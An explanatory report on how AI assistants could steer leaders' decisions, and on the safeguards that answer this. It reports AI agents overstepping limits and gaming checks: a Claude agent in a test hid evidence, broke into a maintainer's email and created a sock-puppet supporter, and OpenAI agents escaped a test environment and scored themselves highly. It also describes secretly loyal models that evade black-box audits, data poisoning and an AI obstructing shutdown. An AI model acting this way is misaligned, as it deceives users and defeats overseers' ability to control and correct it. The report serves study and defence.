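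In February 2025, Grok briefly withheld results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

In May, Grok started making claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk had previously accused the country's leaders of openly pushing for one. When a user asked about the subject, Grok answered that its creators had instructed it to bring the subject up, according to SpaceDaily. A chatbot's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but xAI confirmed in a statement quoted by IT-Online that a change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company called the change unauthorised and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue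 Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), admitted that whoever made the change had bypassed the normal review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

The changes in July were deliberate. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Users soon noticed more conservative answers, which an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) traced to a new system prompt. By July 6, the prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers. The New York Times repeatedly asked Grok questions from an ideology survey. According to FlowingData's (2025) summary of the results, more than half of the answers had moved to the right by July 11, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The Decoder reports that the Times took this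 as a sign that Musk has little control through prompts alone. A short instruction can push a model's answers in a general direction, but it doesn't let the owner choose its opinions precisely.

The same month, Grok 4 turned out to be looking up Musk's views before answering some controversial questions. xAI said that when a user asked what Grok "thought", the model inferred that it should agree with Musk or the company (The Decoder, 2025). xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

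If xAI's explanations are true, these episodes had different causes. Someone inside the company acted without permission in February and May, the owner carried out an announced policy in early July, and Grok 4 gave users the owner's opinions without anyone ordering it. xAI has the most to lose, and outsiders can't check all of its explanations. Even by xAI's account, someone inside the company could change Grok's political answers for the whole public without approval.

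Outsiders noticed these changes because they were crude and affected many users. If the company had changed only what Grok emphasised, or only the answers a few officials received, there might have been no public complaints to investigate. None of these reports shows that an altered answer changed a leader's decision. Trump's reported conversation with Grok about Maduro took place months later, and nobody can tell without the log whether any instruction shaped the answer.

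Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders read the instructions, but it doesn't show what a model learned in training. A developer who wanted to hide an aim would therefore have reason to train it into the model.

### Secret loyalties

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar compare an AI system with a secret loyalty to a spy who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. They mainly worry about a future coup using military AI far more capable than today's. But they also mention that such a system could give misleading technical and strategic advice to opponents of whoever it secretly serves.

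They consider executives at leading AI companies the most likely to introduce a secret loyalty, though a senior employee, a government official or a foreign adversary could also be responsible. They think it would be very difficult at present to do this to a prominent system without anyone noticing, because the training takes a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably see, and the resulting deception is basic and easy to discover.

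They expect this protection to weaken once AI systems do most of the research at AI companies. A chief executive could then order obedient systems to build the loyalty into the next model, with no human engineer involved. That model could pass it on to its successors, including those the company later sells to governments.

Tests might miss a model's secret loyalty because the company may have much better AI than its auditors, who may also lack access to the training data or the model's internal workings. A government that tests the model only when buying it may also be too late, because secretly loyal AI systems inside the company could already have put great effort into preparing it to pass.

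*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on the testing problem. The researchers trained small versions of Qwen, a freely available model, to favour a particular politician. The models did so only with users who held certain extreme views, and behaved like ordinary assistants otherwise. They showed this loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out.

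The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty by talking to the models and examining their output. Five standard techniques failed to reveal it when the auditor didn't know which politician the model served, even if the auditor knew which users would bring out the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in five of 30 attempts (17%) on one model. An automated auditing program also couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from normal ones in realistic conditions.

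So a minister who asks her AI assistant whom it really serves will learn very little from a reassuring answer. An auditor could instead test every plausible combination of beneficiary and circumstance, as Lamerton and Roger suggest. But with 50 possible beneficiaries, 40 circumstances and 20 conversations per combination, this would take 40,000 conversations, and the auditor would still miss a loyalty to someone who wasn't on the list.

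Checking the training data worked better. When one training example in eight was planted, an AI monitor gave its highest concern rating to seven examples in a sample of 100, five of them planted. When only one in 32 was planted, it gave that rating to three, one of them planted. These numbers are small, but even one suspicious example can start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn, however, that someone could write training examples that look harmless.

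Access to a model's internal workings may also help. In earlier research, auditors with such access recovered some hidden aims under controlled conditions. Simple measurements of a model's internal activity also detected some "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. A minister's office that buys an assistant can usually only talk to it, so the office depends on the developer, or on an auditor given access by the developer.

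The experiment shows that a hidden loyalty can survive an audit, but it doesn't show that any commercial assistant has one. The loyalty it tested was also unusually narrow. A loyalty meant to steer ministers on taxes, defence and trade would have to affect many more conversations, which would give auditors more chances to find it.

### Foreign governments and other outsiders

Someone who doesn't own the assistant can still influence it or write to the leader directly. A foreign government might do this to weaken sanctions, and a company might do it to spoil a competitor's bid.

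Researchers at Vanderbilt University documented how a Chinese company, GoLaxy, led influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to an opinion article on the Cypriot news site Philenews. GoLaxy used AI to produce content that matched the political profiles of particular audiences. Someone could tailor content to a politician in the same way, using a profile of which arguments she accepts, whom she trusts and which criticisms worry her.

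But having a profile doesn't mean that the messages based on it work. The operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong are evidence that GoLaxy has tailored content. To show an effect, researchers would need to compare the opinions or choices of people who saw the content with those of similar people who didn't. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found a small gain from tailoring, which is a reason for doubt, though they used little personal information.

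Outsiders can also try to influence a leader through the chatbot the leader uses. Many assistants search the web before answering, so a propagandist can publish pages in the hope that the assistant will repeat them. In one case, according to xAI's explanation reported by The Decoder, a user asked Grok for its surname. Grok had none, so it searched the web, found a viral meme that called it "MechaHitler", and gave that as its answer. The people who spread the meme didn't need access to xAI's computers, and may not have been trying to influence Grok.

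Planted pages should work best on obscure questions. If an assistant finds 200 genuine articles on a country's interest rates, ten false ones make up about 5% of the total. If it finds only five genuine articles on a small port the country wants to sell, ten false ones make up two-thirds. A minister is also less likely to notice an error about the port, because she knows less about it. If she opened the sources, she would see when a page had no named author or evidence, but she might miss a well-made false page in a quick look.

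Planted text can also enter a model's training data. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to teach models a hidden response to a trigger. Those models had up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the response was much simpler than a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's own models needed tens of thousands of training conversations to learn when to favour the politician, whereas one of the same models learned a fixed response to a fixed phrase from fewer than 1,000 examples. An outsider who can only scatter documents across the web would therefore find it easier to plant a fixed response than a loyalty.

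The quality of an answer may also depend on who seems to be asking. In a study published in November 2025, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to write code. Some requests appeared to come from people connected with groups that the Chinese government considers politically sensitive, such as Uyghurs and Tibetans. The code for these users contained many more errors and security weaknesses than the code for others who made identical requests, according to Philenews.

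If the same thing happened with advice, an official from a disfavoured country could get worse analysis than her counterparts without knowing it, because she sees only her own answers. CrowdStrike's method would expose the difference. It works like the reversed-question test, except that the tester changes the user's apparent identity instead of the wording.

CrowdStrike found a difference in code quality but did not establish its cause. As Philenews points out, the model could have learned hostility to Uyghurs from the Chinese internet without anyone intending it. The finding also concerns code, so it isn't evidence that DeepSeek has misled a political leader.

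### An AI with its own aims

In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made the most prominent recent case that an AI could steer people for its own purposes. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself.

He traces the motive to training. Developers reward models for high scores, and models sometimes get those scores by cheating. If developers penalise cheating, a model may learn to hide it better, and people who could discover it become obstacles. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his argument that such a system would prefer people to be distracted or to rely on hacked or manipulated information.

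Such a system would not have to persuade everyone. Christiano said it could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026). If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI had caused the crisis or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI. Christiano also warned that an AI could disrupt people's efforts to agree on a shutdown (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

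Creating doubt can be much easier than changing minds. Suppose a shutdown needs the consent of five parties, such as two governments, two companies and a court, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, all five agree 59% of the time. If false rumours make each party more hesitant and cut its chance of agreeing to 70%, all five agree only 17% of the time, even though each would still probably agree. A possible defence is to let any one of the five order a shutdown, which would make it much harder to block.

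Christiano gave an example from a UK AI Security Institute test of Anthropic's Claude. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence, broke into the maintainer's email and set up a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and backed the first agent's request. Field doesn't say whether the maintainer gave in. The test is evidence that a current model can invent a supporter to put social pressure on someone, which is a small version of the six reports that all came from one source.

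He also discussed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the software site Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they had gained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems and were giving themselves high scores. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) says the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

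Current models have lied, invented a supporter and acted together on a large scale, and some have produced blackmail threats in artificial tests. Their known aims were narrow, such as finishing a task or getting a better score, and none of these cases shows a model targeting a head of government for months to gain power. Christiano worries that the same kind of failure could do far more harm in the more capable systems of 2028.

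His estimates of the danger are, as he says, personal judgments. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November he spoke of a "high risk" within three years. He compared the chance to a coin flip if companies developed AI as fast as they could, but he doesn't expect them to. These figures cover every route to a takeover, including hacking and new weapons, so the chance of a takeover that depends on influencing leaders must be lower.

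Logs of the AI's messages and actions would be the best evidence that it was steering people for its own purposes. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, and one that can break into computers may be able to alter the logs.

### Would the heads of AI companies be first?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that the heads of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets for an AI seeking powerful allies. A company whose leader had become the AI's ally could spread spyware through the code its models write for customers, and could reach almost a billion people through its chatbot. The essay also predicts that these leaders would be easier to convince than most people, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and because people are biased in favour of what they helped to create.

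Chief executives of AI companies also have unusual access to their own systems. Forethought expects companies to increasingly restrict their most powerful systems, but says a chief executive could demand to use them without monitoring. The executive might then spend hours with a system that no outsider has tested, and could grant its requests for more computing power or fewer checks without asking a parliament.

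On the other hand, these executives know better than most politicians that a model can deceive its users. They employ researchers whose job is to look for deception, and their competitors and boards have reasons to question a sudden change of policy. The essay does not test whether AI executives are more persuadable than other people. It cites users who have damaged their own lives under a chatbot's influence as evidence that humans are easy to sway, but it accepts that these users are probably more mentally ill than average.

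One reader of the essay asked what an AI would gain from such an ally if it still needed humans to run the economy. Another replied that the AI could convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots and take over once it no longer needed people. If so, the early stages would look much like ordinary business success, since an honest executive with a safe product would also want to deploy it.

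### Is power too contested to capture?

The essay grew out of an argument with a friend who thought there is "mostly an efficient market for power". He meant that if there were an easy way to gain control over a country, someone would already have used it, and that people, unlike hacked computers, adapt and organise an opposition when someone tries a new one. For example, if a minister began to follow her AI assistant's advice on everything, her rivals would notice and exploit it, journalists would investigate, and other ministers would become more careful.

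*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all took control of countries despite opposition. It argues that an AI could pick several ambitious people, help them all and then concentrate on those who made progress. The essay considers the objection that such men were mostly lucky, and answers that an AI can also wait for a crisis. It adds that an open desire for absolute power is rare in general but common among dictators, which suggests that planning helps.

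Planning to seize power can greatly improve a politician's chances, even if most who plan to do so fail. Suppose that one politician in 100 plans to seize absolute power, and that half of all dictators once had such a plan. Politicians with a plan are then 99 times as likely to become dictators as those without one. But if only 20 politicians in a million become dictators, ten of the 10,000 planners succeed, or one in 1,000. An AI that backed 100 planners and gave them no extra advantage would have about a 10% chance of at least one success. If each planner also had a 5% chance of exposing the AI's involvement, at least one would almost certainly expose it. The historical argument therefore works only if the AI greatly improves its allies' chances or hides its involvement unusually well.

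Davidson gives a stronger reply in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He mentions a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually returned power to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were dissatisfied. The soldiers needed other people's cooperation to run the country. A ruler could ignore those people's opposition if AI systems could do their work.

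The objection is much stronger today than it would be in a highly automated state. Civil servants can delay an order, soldiers can refuse it and investors can sell. An AI that had won over a president would still face all of them. This protection would weaken as AI systems took over their jobs, and observers could track that automation without knowing whether any AI had hidden aims.

Even today, opponents need to know that others agree with them. Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's research on coups, which found that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side, so a small group can succeed if everyone believes that everyone else has accepted the coup. Similarly, if each minister's AI assistant told her that her colleagues had already agreed to a plan, the whole cabinet might accept it even if most ministers opposed it. They could prevent this by speaking to one another directly.

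### Errors that nobody intended

Many leaders could also make similar decisions without anyone planning it, because their AI systems make the same mistakes. The systems learn from much of the same text, and their developers use similar methods. Chen, Green and colleagues found that language models tend to forecast that rising share prices will keep rising, which may be one such shared mistake. If investment committees in several countries relied on such forecasts, they might all pay too much for the same companies.

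The size of the problem depends on how closely the errors resemble one another. Suppose 100 committees each use AI to value chip firms, and each valuation is typically wrong by 10%. The typical error of their average is then

10% × √(r + (1 − r)/100)

where r is the correlation between any two committees' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With r at 0, high and low valuations mostly cancel out, and the average is wrong by only about 1%. With r at 0.25, it is wrong by about 5%. Adding more committees barely helps, because even with a million of them the error would stay at about 5%. A fairly weak similarity between AI systems can therefore leave half of the original error in place.

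The committees might also wrongly take their agreement as evidence that they were right. The danger could be greater in a military crisis. If the AI systems of two hostile governments both overestimated the chance of a surprise attack, each government might put its forces on alert, and each would see the other's alert as proof that its own system's warning was right.

A factual error or an optimism about technology that many AI systems share is more likely to push leaders in the same direction than sycophancy, which can push two leaders in opposite directions. Nobody has yet documented a case in which many leaders made the same bad decision because of a shared AI error, and such a case would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fashion among people who read the same newspapers. Researchers could test for this risk by asking many companies' AI systems the same questions with known answers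 and counting how often the systems give the same wrong answer.

An accidental bias can also become deliberate. Suppose an AI company discovers that its assistant plays down the risks of data centres to a minister, which helps the company get licences. If the company leaves the bias alone, an investigator will find no altered prompt or planted training example. The only evidence that anyone chose to mislead the minister might be an internal message showing that the company knew about the bias.

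## Safeguards for leaders, boards and AI developers

Many of a leader's protections work even if she doesn't know who, if anyone, is steering her assistant. A minister who reads the original objections to a data centre will find the water-use figures her assistant left out, whether the supplier hid them or the assistant made a mistake. Developers and lawmakers have to target particular sources of influence, so their safeguards leave larger gaps.

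### What a leader's office can do

| Procedure | Influence it can block | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down a view before consulting the AI | Unnoticed drift towards the AI's answer | A few minutes | The AI already shaped the briefing behind that view. |
| Ask the question both ways | Sycophancy and loaded questions | A few more queries | The AI has a constant slant, or the user left out a fact. |
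| Use systems from separate suppliers | A slant or secret loyalty in one product | Another subscription, and another company that sees the question | The systems share an error or read the same false document. |
| Have a person argue the other side from original documents | Selective summaries | Hours or days of skilled work | The person borrows the arguments from an AI, or nobody listens. |
| Confirm unusual requests through a second channel | Impersonation | One phone call | Staff skip the call because the request is urgent. |
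| Keep prompts and answers | None at the time, but investigators can trace it later | Storage, and the risk of leaks | Staff use private phones. |

The evidence for these procedures is mostly indirect. The strongest case is for confirming requests through a second channel, because an impostor who controls a video call rarely controls the real person's phone as well. The victims at Arup and in Singapore both discovered the fraud when they contacted the real organisation, and doing so before the transfer would have prevented the loss. The office needs to call a number it already had, since a number in the message may belong to the impostor.

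Writing down a first view makes a later change of mind visible, but it doesn't prevent persuasion. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues rated their opinions before the conversation, and the AI still shifted those opinions by about 13 points. A minister who sees that she has moved from "probably not" to "yes" can ask which fact changed her mind and have someone check it. Her note can also do harm if she treats it as a promise and ignores good advice because she doesn't want to look inconsistent.

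A leader who asks a question twice, leaning a different way each time, should hear some of the arguments that a sycophantic assistant would otherwise leave out. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot favoured arguments that supported the user's leaning. Using a second supplier protects against a slant in the product itself, but each additional company learns what the leader is considering. House Judiciary Committee Democrats warned in their letter to Trump that unsecured chatbots create national security risks. If a president asks three companies' chatbots about a military raid, three companies could leak it instead of one.

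A human opponent is the most expensive of these safeguards and probably the most useful for a large decision, although the persuasion experiments didn't test one. The AI's lead over champion debaters seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied, so the opponent should have a day to prepare a written case rather than raise objections in a meeting. The opponent also needs the original documents, because someone who reads only the AI's summary can't know what it omits.

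Applying all six procedures to every decision would leave an office little time for other work. Saving the chats and confirming odd requests take so little effort that they can be routine, while a human opponent makes sense mainly when a decision is large or hard to reverse.

### A board with 48 hours

In a hypothetical case, a pension fund's seven directors receive a proposal at 9 a.m. on Monday to pay $300 million for a company that makes hospital ventilators. The seller wants an answer by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The fund's analysts wrote the proposal with help from an AI system, which values the company at $360 million.

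The chair first phones the fund's chief investment officer and the seller's bank, using numbers the fund already has. If either knew nothing about the offer, the purchase would stop. Both confirm it, and the bank adds that another bidder is interested.

Before the directors open the proposal, they read the company's audited accounts, and each writes down what the company seems to be worth. Their estimates average $310 million. They also agree not to buy if nobody can trace a major claim to an original document, or if the checks bring the value below $320 million, because they want a $20 million margin for surprises. They set these rules early because they will be tempted to relax them after spending two days on the deal.

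The directors then read the proposal, and their average estimate rises to $350 million. That is 80% of the way from their earlier estimate to the AI's figure, so they should spend most of the remaining time testing that figure.

On Monday afternoon the analysts ask the AI system for a new valuation in two separate conversations. It produces a figure of $372 million when they suggest that $300 million is a bargain, and $341 million when they suggest that the price is too high. The wording evidently affects the valuation, but both figures are well above $320 million. A system from another supplier, given the same documents, gives $350 million. A less careful board might stop checking here because every AI valuation is in favour.

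On Tuesday a lawyer and an analyst who had no part in the proposal read the company's contracts. They find that its largest customer, which brings in 30% of the profits, can cancel if the company is sold. The folder contained only the seller's summary of the contracts, which left out this clause. The two AI systems had agreed partly because they had both read that summary.

Without that customer, the company would be worth about 70% of $360 million, or $252 million. The lawyer thinks the customer is as likely to leave as to stay, which makes the company worth $306 million on average. That is below $320 million, so the board won't buy on Wednesday. It doesn't need to know whether the seller's summary was careless or dishonest.

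The customer promises an answer by Friday, so the directors consider asking for two more days, although the other bidder might buy the company first. The fund gains $60 million from the purchase if the customer stays and loses $48 million if the customer leaves, so buying on Wednesday is worth $6 million on average (half of 60 minus half of 48).

Waiting lets the board buy only if the customer stays. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the other bidder gets the company first. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.7 × $60 million, or $21 million. It remains the better choice unless the chance of losing the company is above 80%.

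Delay isn't always this worthwhile. Without such a clause in the contracts, the same two days would have cost the fund an average of $18 million (30% of $60 million) and produced no new information. The board therefore starts with the checks it can finish in 48 hours, and asks for more time only if one of them raises a question that the board could answer with more time.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

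Offices can check an assistant's answers, but only its developer can decide how to train it and whether to release it. Several developers have published frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the steps the company will take if a model acquires them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" when people consult it on certain high-stakes matters. The model must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

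Google tests a new model before its first release outside the company. If the results reach an "alert threshold", set to give early warning, the company assesses how close the model is to the real threshold and draws up a response. This could include further training, monitoring, identity checks on users or closing accounts. A model that has crossed the real threshold also needs a *safety case*, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before release.

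The published tests, by Akbulut and colleagues, measured Gemini 3 Pro's use of manipulative techniques separately from its effect on people. The team used another AI model to detect eight techniques in the replies and checked that model's accuracy against 5,401 human judgments. Measuring both use and effect matters because a developer could train a model to avoid all eight techniques and still leave it very persuasive.

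The results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. Given this variation, results from online volunteers may not hold for ministers either. The tests covered only typed conversations between one person and one model and did not examine highly personalised manipulation. Google's framework also gives no figure for how large an effect would cross the threshold, so outsiders can't use the published results to check the company's decision.

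The threshold covers misuse, where someone uses the model to manipulate other people. A model that manipulates a leader for its own aims falls under a separate part of the framework, which deals with whether a model could hide its actions well enough to undermine human control. Neither part is designed for a company that slants its own assistant. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by insiders for now, but these can't stop an order from the company's leaders.

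Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that crosses the manipulation threshold, because it expects the harm to develop fairly slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That is plausible for a propaganda campaign aimed at millions of people, which journalists can expose and opponents can answer, but less plausible if a model manipulates a president in a private conversation and the president acts within the hour.

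### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. The original framework had tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The company's recent models had by then reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

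Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but didn't say which ones it fails. It also concluded that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on labelling the origin of digital content and its support for state laws on the subject.

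These examples suggest that the company had mass propaganda in mind. But a war that one leader started on an assistant's bad advice could also meet the definition of severe harm, and the deaths would be irreversible. The newness criterion is harder to meet, since human advisers have also talked leaders into wars. The measurability criterion has become partly easier to meet, because experiments since then have measured persuasion in conversation quite precisely, but they have not measured the influence of an adviser whom a leader has trusted for a year.

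The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion entirely instead of moving it to its list of risks that need more research. That list still covers parts of the problem, with one entry on models that can carry out a long attack by themselves, deceiving people where necessary, and another on models that undermine their own safeguards. Neither entry would require OpenAI to test whether an assistant can persuade a minister to adopt a policy.

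OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion to three other safeguards: limits on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The limits apply to customers, so they don't address a slant in the assistant itself.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values that include honesty and human agency. Models should help users make their own decisions, but the company said current models don't yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is also changing its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the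 framework's 2025 version. It is not yet clear whether persuasion will return to the framework.

Anthropic's position lies between the two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, saying the ability was not well enough understood. The policy was published before AI beat champion debaters. Anthropic has also published research on persuasion, and it uses a written "constitution" to guide its models, to which CNA compares OpenAI's new Model Spec. A constitution can tell a model not to manipulate people, but it doesn't set a level of persuasive ability at which the company would delay a release.

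### Audits for hidden aims

An audit for hidden aims checks whether a model is already serving someone without telling its users, while a persuasion test measures what the model can do when told to persuade. Conversation alone can miss a narrow secret loyalty, so an audit is limited by how much access the developer allows to the training data and the model's internal activity.

The developer largely decides whether to grant that access. OpenAI promises outside evaluation of the abilities it tracks if it decides a release warrants this, and only "when available and feasible". An internal group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leaders can reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. This arrangement can catch an accident or a disloyal employee. It is weaker against leaders who want the hidden aim themselves, because the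 board would have to notice the problem and overrule them.

OpenAI's remedy for models that hide their abilities during tests is to assume they are more capable than they appear. Auditors can't take a similar precaution against hidden aims, because they would need to know whom the model serves.

Audits take skilled labour and expose trade secrets, so developers have reasons to resist them. A government that buys an AI assistant for its ministers could make an independent audit a condition of the contract. The government would also need notice of every change to the model or its standing instructions, because an audit covers only the version the auditors examined.

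### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only when the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the Act therefore defines manipulation mainly by its outcome, so a developer testing a model before release can't tell from the model's behaviour alone whether it breaks the law.

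Suppose an AI assistant falsely tells the minister that the whole cabinet backs the data-centre licence, and she signs. The technique is deceptive and changed her decision, but a prosecutor would also have to show significant harm, which is difficult if the data centre turns out to be useful. Selectively presenting true facts might not count as a deceptive technique. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where a mistaken decision could do the most damage.

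The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, addresses influence over leaders more directly. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce, and its definition includes the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess a risk under the code that its own framework no longer tracks. But the code is voluntary, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable, within the code's general requirements.

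Records laws help investigators after a decision has been made. Even if courts agree with House Judiciary Committee Democrats that the Presidential Records Act covers chatbot conversations, the White House may have no copy of a conversation on a visitor's phone. A saved chat also leaves out the supplier's hidden instructions to the model. An office that wants to reconstruct an answer later should record the date and the model's version, and ask the supplier to preserve the instructions.

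The Act does not apply to a fund's board or a chief executive. Companies have their own duties to keep records, but a director who consults a chatbot on a private account may leave no record in the company's files.

Lobbying law mostly doesn't cover chatbots because it regulates people who are paid to contact officials. The US lobbying register wouldn't show that an AI company had told its chatbot to play down the case for regulation. A law could require AI companies to disclose any instruction that concerns their own commercial or political interests. If companies complied, this would reveal hidden instructions, but not biases that came from training.

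### Would strict limits remove useful advice?

Critics of strict limits on AI persuasion can point out that persuasive answers are often useful. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people largely by giving them information. A developer that made its assistant less persuasive might also make it less informative, and a minister using it would then miss some good reasons as well as bad ones.

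Safeguards may make a model less useful. In Google's tests, participants found the model less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on health than on finance or public policy. Akbulut and colleagues think its built-in safeguards on health topics may be partly responsible, though they didn't test that explanation.

When manipulation is rare, a filter can also block more honest answers than manipulative ones. Suppose an assistant gives a minister's office 1,000 answers a year, of which ten are manipulative. A filter that blocks 80% of the manipulative answers and 5% of the honest ones would stop eight manipulative answers and about 50 honest ones. It would be worth having only if a manipulative answer did more than about six times as much harm as an honest answer did good. That may well be true of advice on a war or a merger, but probably not of help with a speech.

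The objection is therefore strong against limits on how much an assistant may change people's minds, but much weaker against rules about deception and secrecy. In Google's tests, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind, so a model that stopped making them would probably lose little persuasiveness. A minister loses no useful advice when a supplier discloses the assistant's instructions or her office saves the chat.

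Human checks take time but do not remove any of the AI's answers, and an office can adjust them more easily than a developer can adjust a model for millions of users. The pension fund's directors kept all of the AI's analysis. The checks took a lawyer and an analyst two days, and the directors may have lost the company as a result.
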